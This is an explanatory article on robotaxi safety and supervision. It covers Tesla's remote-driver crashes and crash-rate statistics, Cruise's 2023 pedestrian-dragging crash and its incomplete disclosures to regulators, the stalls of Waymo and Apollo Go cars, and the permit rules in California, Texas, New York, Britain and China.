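Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that it allows remote staff to drive its cars as a "final escalation maneuver" when everything else has failed, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. TechSpot reports that they are all Tesla employees in Austin or Palo Alto.

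In July 2025, a car stopped on the right-hand side of an Austin street and would not continue. The monitor asked for help. A remote driver took control, sped up, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote driver drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

In both cases, the car had stopped before the remote driver took over. It could have blocked traffic, but it was not about to hit a fence. After the call for help, the remote driver set the car moving again while seeing the street only on a screen, with a slight delay.

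The monitor could see the street directly but had no steering wheel. They could presumably still have stopped the car, but either didn't try or tried too late. A monitor has to guess whether the remote driver has noticed an obstacle, much as a safety driver has to guess whether the ADS has. The monitor may be even slower to step in, because few people expect a colleague to hit a fence. Tesla's arrangement divided the full view and full control between two people, whereas a safety driver in the driver's seat would have had both and could have driven the car out.

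The third such crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A car was stuck at a dead end, and a remote driver drove it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter article based on NHTSA's data, puts the total at five by the end of September. In two of the five reports, Tesla did not list a remote operator in the driver field, and only the description shows that one was driving.

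Tesla's crash reports include only collisions, so Electrek's argument that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how good the remote drivers are. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote staff drive, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate. If they have rescued thousands of cars, five slow crashes may be acceptable. The speed limit also seems to have limited the harm, since none of the three crashes with published details caused more than a minor injury.

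Other companies have mostly avoided this risk. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, an American robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Waymo's staff can remotely move a stuck car at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but the company says it has never done this outside training. Tesla will find it harder to stop using remote driving as it adds Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals for someone at the scene to use.

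### One crash every 57,000 miles

In early 2026, several news outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers. The calculation came from Electrek, as Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, noted. Tesla had by then reported 14 crashes, and Electrek estimated that its cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January:

800,000 / 14 ≈ 57,000 miles per crash.

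This figure is based on only 14 crashes, so chance alone could change it a lot. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the 95% confidence interval runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

The interval does not account for errors in the mileage, which is an extrapolation. Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November, and Electrek added roughly 100,000 for the following six weeks. But in late October, Tesla had reported a total of only 250,000 miles. If both of Tesla's figures measure the same thing, the fleet drove 450,000 miles in about five and a half weeks and then slowed sharply. At the faster pace, it would have reached about 1.2 million miles by mid-January, or one crash per 86,000 miles. More likely, Tesla's two figures cover different kinds of driving, in which case it is unclear which one should be used to calculate a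 rate for the 14 crashes.

If Tesla's "paid" miles are only those driven with a paying passenger, Electrek divided the crashes from all driving by the mileage from only part of it. At least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger in the car, and the descriptions of two others leave this unclear. Counting only crashes with a passenger on board would leave five to seven, or one per 114,000 to 160,000 miles.

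### Are the robotaxis worse than human drivers?

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compares Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles with two estimates for human drivers. Tesla estimates in its safety report that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. That would mean about 3.5 collisions over the same distance, so Tesla's count would be four times as high. NHTSA estimates one crash every 500,000 miles, or 1.6 over that distance, which would make Tesla's count more than eight times as high.

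The second benchmark is unfair to Tesla because it covers only crashes reported to the police, as EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) acknowledges. According to a Tesla methodology page, NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property. Adjusting for that changes the benchmark from one crash per 500,000 miles to one per 200,000, the adjusted figure EVXL uses. Tesla's crash rate would still be 3.5 times the adjusted benchmark, and nearly twice the benchmark even at the low end of its confidence interval.

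However, the adjusted benchmark probably still leaves out many contacts of the kind Tesla reported. Few people would remember touching a kerb at 2 mph while parking, or report it in a survey. If only half of Tesla's 14 reported contacts would count as crashes for a human driver, its rate would be one crash per 114,000 miles, with an interval from 55,000 to 284,000. That range includes the human figure of 200,000.

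The robotaxis also spent most of their time on city streets, while national averages include long highway journeys, on which drivers have fewer crashes per mile. Notebookcheck makes a similar point about Tesla's own statistics, noting that driving on an empty highway carries a different risk from driving in central Austin at rush hour.

Crashes with injuries are better for comparison because companies and drivers are less likely to overlook them. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, which covers Austin and four other areas, is 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about three in 800,000 miles. Tesla had two over about that distance. With so few crashes, its true rate could be well below the human rate or more than twice as high, but the data do not support the claim that its cars were several times more dangerous.

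Waymo, another robotaxi fleet that reports under the same federal order, is also a fairer benchmark than the average driver. In October 2025, Electrek counted 1,267 Waymo crashes in 125 million driverless miles, or one per 98,600 miles. Tesla's estimated rate is 1.7 times as high, but Waymo's rate lies just inside Tesla's confidence interval.

The critics' best argument is that a supervised car ought to do better than an ordinary driver, and Tesla's record doesn't show that it did. This argument doesn't depend on a precise ratio. Electrek wrote that every Tesla in these figures carried a person whose whole job was to prevent crashes. In May, after reading the descriptions, Electrek accepted that the ADS was not at fault in most of the crashes, but it still criticized the remote drivers and Tesla's year of secrecy.

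### Tesla's own figures

Tesla prefers to emphasise the severity of crashes. In July 2026, its head of AI claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 miles without a monitor (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The unmonitored cars had been in nine crashes by the end of that month, according to Motorhead, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. Three of the nine happened in May, and they appear to include the tree stump in Houston and a metal chain across a car park entrance in Dallas. The chain is the same kind of obstacle that a monitored car hit in Austin eight months earlier.

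Tesla published a fuller safety report in October. It covers 3.1 million miles without a monitor between 22 January and 18 October, more than two-thirds of them in Austin. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes the results, which can be set against Tesla's estimates for human drivers over the same distance:

| | Robotaxis | Expected from human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate |
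|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | About 0.01% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Crashes with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The last column does not come from Tesla and assumes that Tesla's estimates are right. The result for pedestrians and cyclists is almost meaningless, since human drivers would probably have hit none either. The result for airbags is much stronger. Tesla's benchmark looks reasonable, because Waymo's would give slightly more crashes over this distance, about 12 with an injury and 5 with an airbag deployment.

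The figure of zero injuries is less reliable because Tesla counts only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and an occupant of the SUV went to hospital. Even with that crash included, the robotaxis had far fewer injury crashes than estimated for human drivers. The cars drive mostly at low speeds and stay off highways, which helps explain why so few people were hurt. The median speed in Tesla's 43 robotaxi crash reports up to September was about 1 mph, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

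Crash figures also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. According to TecnoAndroid, NHTSA is looking into reports that the robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools.

### Did the monitors make a difference?

Tesla has not published how often the monitors stopped a car, as ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* points out, so nobody outside the company can work out how many crashes they prevented. The crashes that happened with a monitor on board therefore do not show that monitors were useless, because the monitors may have prevented anywhere from zero to dozens of others.

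Electrek assumed in March that monitors were preventing some crashes, so that the cars would do even worse without them. The later data allow a rough test. Motorhead counts 24 crashes without a monitor in nearly 2 million miles up to the end of September:

| | Crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a monitor, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
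| Without a monitor, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The crash rate did not rise after Tesla removed the monitors, and may have fallen. Waymo's replays suggest that its safety drivers in Phoenix prevented 59% of contacts. If Tesla's monitors had prevented the same share and nothing else had changed, the unmonitored cars would have had about 85 crashes instead of 24. Either Tesla's monitors prevented a much smaller share, or other changes made up for their absence.

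A fall in the crash rate is very weak evidence about the monitors' effect, because much else changed too. The unmonitored cars ran newer software, and Tesla began with a single car in a small area, presumably one where it expected few problems. It later added new cities and the Cybercab. The two mileage figures may also measure different kinds of driving, since the first appears to cover paid miles and the second all miles without a monitor.

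The crash rate also seems to have fallen within the unmonitored period. Motorhead emphasises that crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet grew faster. Up to the end of July, the unmonitored cars crashed roughly once every 40,000 to 50,000 miles, based on Tesla's July mileage. In August and September, they drove about 1.5 million miles and had 15 crashes, or one every 100,000 miles. With so few crashes, the improvement is uncertain, but the figures do not support the newsletter's claim that crashes grew faster than mileage.

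Tesla's Cybercab crashes show how misleading it can be to compare supervised and unsupervised cars. By November, Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes, four in driverless cars in Austin and four in test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). The driverless cars were all travelling at less than 5 mph, and nobody was hurt. One of the supervised cars hit another vehicle at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and Webtekno reports injuries in two of the supervised crashes. The supervised crashes were probably worse because Tesla put supervisors in the cars it sent onto faster roads, not because supervisors make a Cybercab more dangerous.

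Tesla could answer much of the question from its own records. It presumably logs every time a monitor stops a car, and it could replay those events, as Waymo did, to estimate which would have ended in a crash. It could also check how quickly monitors reacted and whether they tended to miss hazards behind the car or on its left.

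## Cruise in San Francisco: failures in a car with nobody on board

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that had offered driverless rides in the city since 2021. Cruise relied on remote assistance staff in Arizona, whereas Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin carried an employee who could order a stop.

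Cruise (2024) commissioned two reviews of the crash and filed them with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. Exponent, an engineering firm, analysed what the car did, and Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, examined what Cruise told officials. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two reviews into one timeline and drew safety lessons, which neither firm had set out to do. He advises readers to assume that both reviews show Cruise in the best possible light.

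### The crash, second by second

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off across Market Street. On the far side, a woman began to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She got past the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

Time zero in this table is when the robotaxi first touched her. The last column is an inference, since nobody was in the car.

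| Seconds | What happened | What a safety driver could have done |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the robotaxi's lane while it speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph | Slow down |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Slow down in case she turns back |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph | Brake hard, with about 2 seconds to spare |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Too late to avoid her |
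| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph | Too late to avoid her |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph | Press the brake and hold it |
| 1.78 | It stops | Hold the brake |
| 1.83 | It sets off again with her underneath | Brake |
| 5.8 | It detects a wheel problem and begins to stop | Brake |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having reached 7.7 mph | Keep the car still and call for help |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions. As with the NTSB's figure for Tempe, adding the two times is too pessimistic. Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact. On that basis, a driver had

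2.9 − 0.78 ≈ 2.1 seconds

from the moment the Nissan hit her. Most drivers would still have been too slow. A safety driver who was already watching the woman might have managed it, since Exponent puts reactions to an expected hazard at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. But they would have had to brake for a collision in the next lane before she entered their own, and Exponent expects only some drivers to do that.

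Koopman argues that a supervisor might have slowed the car well before then. The ADS had accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and he considers that acceleration a possible breach of California law. But the prediction was correct, and the Nissan's driver accelerated towards her too. Many safety drivers would probably have let the car continue.

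### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi braked because it detected something in its path, although it no longer recognised a person. Just before the impact, its lidar could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the ADS recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off to find a place to stop.

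A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the automated driving system did not track them. The car stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others. Otherwise it could have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed, so this was a silent failure.

The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, far too short a time for anyone to act. But a safety driver would have felt the impact 1.8 seconds before the car set off again, and might have seen the pedestrian on the bonnet. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A safety driver would therefore probably have had a foot on the brake before the dragging began. Even one who took three seconds to react would have braked about a second after the car set off again,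 and the car would probably have dragged her less than half as far.

Intervening would also have required much less vigilance than in Tempe, because the impact would have alerted even someone looking at a phone. A human monitor with only a stop switch might have done almost as well as a safety driver, because nobody needed to steer.

A shaken safety driver might still have let the car pull over, as drivers usually do after a minor collision, without realising that someone was underneath. Nobody on board could have prevented all of the woman's injuries, because the front wheel ran over her a quarter of a second after contact.

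The remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car had been dragging her for up to three seconds. One operator described seeing her thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Another said the car was already pulling over. Their video was slightly delayed, so even an instant command to stop would have prevented only the last part of the car's movement.

A safety driver could have done more after the crash, by calling an ambulance at once and telling the company about the dragging the same evening. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander did, and the first responders arrived about eight minutes after the crash. Cruise initially classed the crash as minor. Its staff in general did not learn of the dragging until 3:45 a.m., more than six hours later, when an engineer who had examined the car's data posted a message.

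### How Cruise lost its permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, met Cruise the day after the crash. By then more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let officials ask about it. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of that day's meetings, where nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw.

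Cruise was even less open with the press. It showed reporters a clip that left out the dragging and told them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise kept repeating this statement after senior managers knew about the dragging, because they wanted to correct early reports that blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash and feared more bad headlines. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

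The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of not disclosing the second movement, which the DMV said it had learned about from another agency. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

Koopman thinks that poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced Cruise to stop. The timing partly supports him, since the DMV let the cars keep running for three weeks after the crash and acted about a week after Cruise shared the full video. But the video also showed that the car had behaved more dangerously than Cruise had described, so the timing doesn't show whether the DMV acted because of the poor disclosure or the danger.

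The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them. It interviewed Cruise's staff and contractors but no officials, so its evidence was one-sided. It was also working for both Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) points out that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions. The firm's conclusion about intent looks generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

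Cruise stopped its driverless service and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise's chief executive had resigned and that the company had dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

In April 2024, Cruise returned to the road in Phoenix with people driving its cars manually. In May it switched the ADS back on there with safety drivers at the wheel, returning to the first stage of a staged rollout. In December 2024, GM said it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the work to driver assistance for private cars. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, so its road record cannot show whether the changes made after the recall would have worked in an empty car.

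### Cars that stop and stay put

Before the crash, San Francisco officials had complained mostly about Cruise cars blocking traffic or emergency crews. In August 2023, a line of stopped Cruise cars clogged streets in North Beach. The same month, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck, injuring its passenger, and the DMV then asked Cruise to scale back. Koopman considers such incidents clear warnings that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, since a driver could have moved the car.

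He also suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have led Cruise to program its cars to pull over so quickly after a collision. He would have the car wait for remote staff to check the scene first, which takes a few seconds after a single crash. But a car that waits for a person whenever it is unsure will block the road if that person is busy, as Waymo's cars did two years later.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many cars asked at once that requests backed up and cars waited in the road. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

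City records are less favorable. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. If all of them happened at dark signals, there was roughly one stop for every four or five signals crossed, though ordinary gridlock must have caused some. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another delayed firefighters heading to the burning substation that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times, for a total of nearly three hours.

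Staff had to remove only about 60 cars by hand. Most of the others must have started moving again without a staff visit, so remote assistance mostly worked, but far too slowly.

### Why remote help runs out

Remote assistance needs few staff because cars normally need help at different times. In a power cut, many cars can need help at once. If 70 agents are on duty, as Waymo later reported for its whole fleet, and each request takes two minutes, they can clear 35 requests a minute. If 350 cars call at the same moment, clearing all the requests takes ten minutes, far longer than the network delay of a quarter of a second or less. Safety drivers avoid this queue because each one handles only one car.

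The real queue was probably harder to clear than this. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if each agent handles one car at a time. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

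Remote advice also has limits, even when an agent answers promptly. In a passenger's video from Atlanta, a Waymo stops sideways across a road during a three-point turn, and the agent says the car is "not taking my suggestion". Attack of the Fanboy, which reported the incident in *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot*, could not verify the story with Waymo. A safety driver would have finished the turn. A remote driver could have tried to, but Tesla's crashes in Austin suggest that remote driving has its own risks.

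Remote help stops if the connection fails. The San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An earthquake could do the same over a wider area, when ambulances and fire engines most need clear roads. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can cope with an earthquake.

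### The stoppage in Wuhan

The largest reported failure of this kind in China began at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. A traffic officer quoted by GDN Online said at least 100 were affected. The local fleet has more than 1,000 cars, according to Caixin Global (2026). Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries.

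Some of the cars stopped on an expressway. The doors opened, but several passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes videos of other vehicles running into the back of stationary robotaxis. One passenger needed half an hour to reach customer support, according to a journalist's post quoted by ForkLog (2026).

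Stopping on an expressway can be one of the most dangerous responses when an ADS is in trouble, although engineers usually treat a stop as the safe one. In Wuhan, it also left passengers to decide for themselves whether to stay in the car.

Customer service agents blamed the network for the stoppage, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had not confirmed this. If the agents were right, the fault that stopped the cars may also have cut remote staff off from them.

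The following comparison of who could have helped is a judgment based on these cases:

| Problem | Safety driver | Attendant without controls | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits someone and moves again | Holds the brake | Calls an ambulance | Connects too late |
| Dark traffic lights across a city | Drives on | Keeps passengers calm | Works until a queue forms |
| Failure on an expressway | Drives off it, if the manual controls still work | Helps passengers decide when to get out | Useless if the connection has failed |
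| Ambulance behind the car | Moves aside at once | Explains the delay to the crew | Depends on how soon someone answers |

An attendant could have done little to help the ambulance in San Francisco. An attendant would have been most useful in Wuhan, where passengers needed advice at least as much as they needed a driver.

### Have the remedies worked?

After the power cut, Waymo said it was giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also promised better emergency planning and said it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The announcement gives no figures for how much the update reduces these requests, and only another large power cut would test the update properly.

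Other unusual conditions have since stopped driverless cars. Idling Waymos ran out of charge during holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A safety driver might have left the jam before the battery ran out, but could not have moved the car afterwards.

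Flooding has been harder to fix. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Another then drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November, Waymos stopped at flooded junctions in San Francisco and other drivers had to go round them. Engineers face a version of Cruise's dilemma, because a car that moves too readily may drive into deep water, while one that is too cautious blocks the street. A person on board can often judge the depth by watching other cars.

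Waymo suspended its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m. during the November flood, too late to prevent that morning's blockages. In the earlier December power cut, it had stopped only after the mayor demanded it, according to GSMinfo. The company may have learned to pause sooner, as Koopman recommended, which costs far less than putting a driver in every car.

The same month, Waymo issued another recall because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One Waymo had tried to drive past a police car that was weaving across a freeway to hold back traffic. California had already barred the company from the state's freeways.

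Each of these later failures had a different cause, so none of them shows that the power-cut update doesn't work. But they suggest that fixing one unusual situation at a time leaves many others unfixed. San Francisco has begun to use a blunter remedy at large events, keeping robotaxis out of the area with digital boundaries.

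## Permits, laws and evidence for taking the driver out

California issues separate permits for testing with and without a safety driver, so when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, the company could still test with a safety driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads and whether someone must sit at the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

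### California's stages

California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for a deployment permit, which allows commercial use. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for cars or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

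Besides the mileage, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the rules, requires a company that wants to test without a driver to submit a year's record of system failures, collisions and hard braking. The company must also keep a communication link to its cars and answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds.

The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of injury. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the agency a lot of discretion.

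The CPUC runs four passenger programmes, each of which requires a DMV permit first. CPUC (2022) sets out the conditions:

| CPUC programme | DMV permit needed | Safety driver | Fares | Shared rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Testing with a driver | Required | No | No |
| Driverless Pilot | Driverless testing | Not required | No | No |
| Drivered Deployment | Deployment | Required | Yes | Yes |
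| Driverless Deployment | Deployment | Not required | Yes | Depends on the company's safety plan |

For both driverless programmes, companies must also submit a plan for protecting passengers, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. These conditions may change because the commission is rewriting its rules. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) is a proposal one commissioner made in September.

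Approval from one agency does not guarantee quick approval from the other. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion to most of the Bay Area and Southern California in 2025, but the CPUC did not approve it until 14 August 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

A company's duties also depend on where its employee sits and how it classifies its system. The DMV counts someone as a test driver only if they are in the driver's seat, so a monitor in the passenger seat, as in Tesla's Austin cars, would not qualify. Tesla's Bay Area service has a driver at the wheel and uses a system that Tesla classifies as Level 2, so the CPUC does not require Tesla to file the mileage and stoppage reports that Waymo and Zoox must file, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). As a result, the public learns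 less about this supervised service than about its driverless competitors.

### How Nuro, Lucid and Uber removed the driver

Uber sold its own self-driving division in 2020 and now works with other developers. One of them is Nuro, a Californian company whose software drives an electric SUV made by Lucid. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* and Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, give most of the dates:

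| Date | Step | People in the car |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Road tests begin | Safety driver |
| April 2026 | Uber employees can book rides | Safety driver and employees |
| May 2026 | DMV allows driverless tests | Safety driver, for another six months |
| November 2026 | Driverless tests begin in four cities south of San Francisco | Nobody |
| Next | Driverless rides for employees | Employees |
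| Early 2027 | Planned public launch | Paying passengers |

The employee rides in April partly tested passenger pickups and drop-offs, which are among the hardest parts of the job, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. In May, Nuro also received a Drivered Pilot permit from the CPUC. EVMagz reported that the two May permits did not allow driverless passenger rides or fares.

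Nuro's driverless testing permit from the DMV covered two counties, day and night, at up to 45 mph, according to Electrek. TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch* reports that Nuro had already held a driverless permit for six years, but only for a slow delivery vehicle, and that it said in May it wasn't ready to test the Lucid without a driver. Nuro couldn't remove the driver until it had the permit, and it then had to judge for itself when the car was ready.

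The partners had planned to launch in late 2026. Nuro's chief operating officer said the company needed to refine the product and complete the final permits, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). The new minimum mileage is unlikely to cause much of the delay. The partners have about 100 cars, which would reach a combined 50,000 miles if each drove for 25 hours at an average of 20 mph.

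### Texas, New York, Britain and China

Texas requires much less evidence than California before a company removes the driver. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, a commercial operator needs the state's authorization. To get it, the company must declare that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the automated driving system fails, and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The law sets no minimum number of supervised miles, though the state can suspend a company whose cars endanger the public. Tesla could therefore remove its monitors in Austin without first passing through stages like California's.

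New York traffic law requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel. The state's exemption for testing autonomous vehicles, first passed in 2017, still requires a licensed person in the driver's seat. In early 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan within weeks for lack of support.

Britain lets companies run trials under existing law if a safety driver or remote operator is ready to take over. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. The government plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027 and has created a permit scheme for passenger pilots in the meantime. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London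 is Transport for London.

China's national guidelines from December 2023 require a driver or safety officer on board conditionally or highly automated taxis. A fully automated taxi may use a remote safety officer instead, if the city government agrees and the taxi stays within a designated area. The company must then have at least one remote officer for every three cars. China's grading standard defines "fully automated" as Level 5, which no robotaxi has reached. Cities such as Wuhan have nevertheless allowed Level 4 taxis to run with no driver or safety officer on board.

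The Chinese ratio is far stricter than Waymo's practice of about one assistance agent for every 43 cars. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need 334 officers on duty in China, but about 23 at Waymo's ratio. More staff would have shortened the queue for help during San Francisco's power cut, but they could have done little in Wuhan if the network had failed, as customer service agents said.

### Should the law require a person on board?

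In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every self-driving car and a study of the effects on the city before commercial service began. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, supported it. Unions argue that driverless cars threaten their members' jobs and that a person on board can handle emergencies that the software cannot.

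Waymo opposes requirements for a human operator and points to the safety record of its driverless cars. Such a requirement would also remove much of the commercial reason for developing driverless cars, because the company would still have to pay someone for every hour a car was on the road.

Organisations of blind people have generally supported driverless cars because the cars offer independence and some human drivers refuse to carry guide dogs. But a wheelchair user may need someone to help them board and to secure the chair. An attendant who can't drive could do that, so this is a reason to have staff on some trips, but not to require a safety driver on all of them.

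The safety benefit of requiring a safety driver depends on how well the car already drives. Waymo's driverless record suggests that safety drivers could prevent at most about one injury crash every 2.9 million miles. Covering that distance at 20 mph would take 145,000 hours and cost about $4.4 million in labour at $30 an hour. A city could probably prevent more injuries by spending that money on safer junctions. For a company with untested software, the cost per crash prevented could be far lower.

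It therefore makes more sense for the law to require a safety driver until a company has produced good evidence that its cars are safe without one than to require one permanently. This does not address the unions' argument about jobs. If a city wants to protect drivers' incomes, it should weigh that aim openly against the cost of rides, because a safety rule is a poor way to make that decision.

California has repeatedly considered a similar requirement for heavy trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill in 2023, arguing that the DMV already had enough authority to regulate the trucks.

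For robotaxis, the state has instead tried to ensure that human help arrives quickly. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), Senate Bill 1246 lets local authorities fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028. This addresses the stalled cars that San Francisco complained about and costs much less than putting a driver in every car. However, the fine applies only after 30 minutes, which is a very long time for an ambulance to wait.

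### What the rules ask of a safety driver

Two voluntary documents describe good practice for safety drivers in the United States. SAE's guidance on testing prototypes, J3018, advises companies to train drivers for the particular system, to match the training and test routes to the prototype's maturity, and to move from closed courses to public roads in steps. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guide gives more detail about the drivers themselves, including whom to recruit, when they should rest and how to keep them off their phones.

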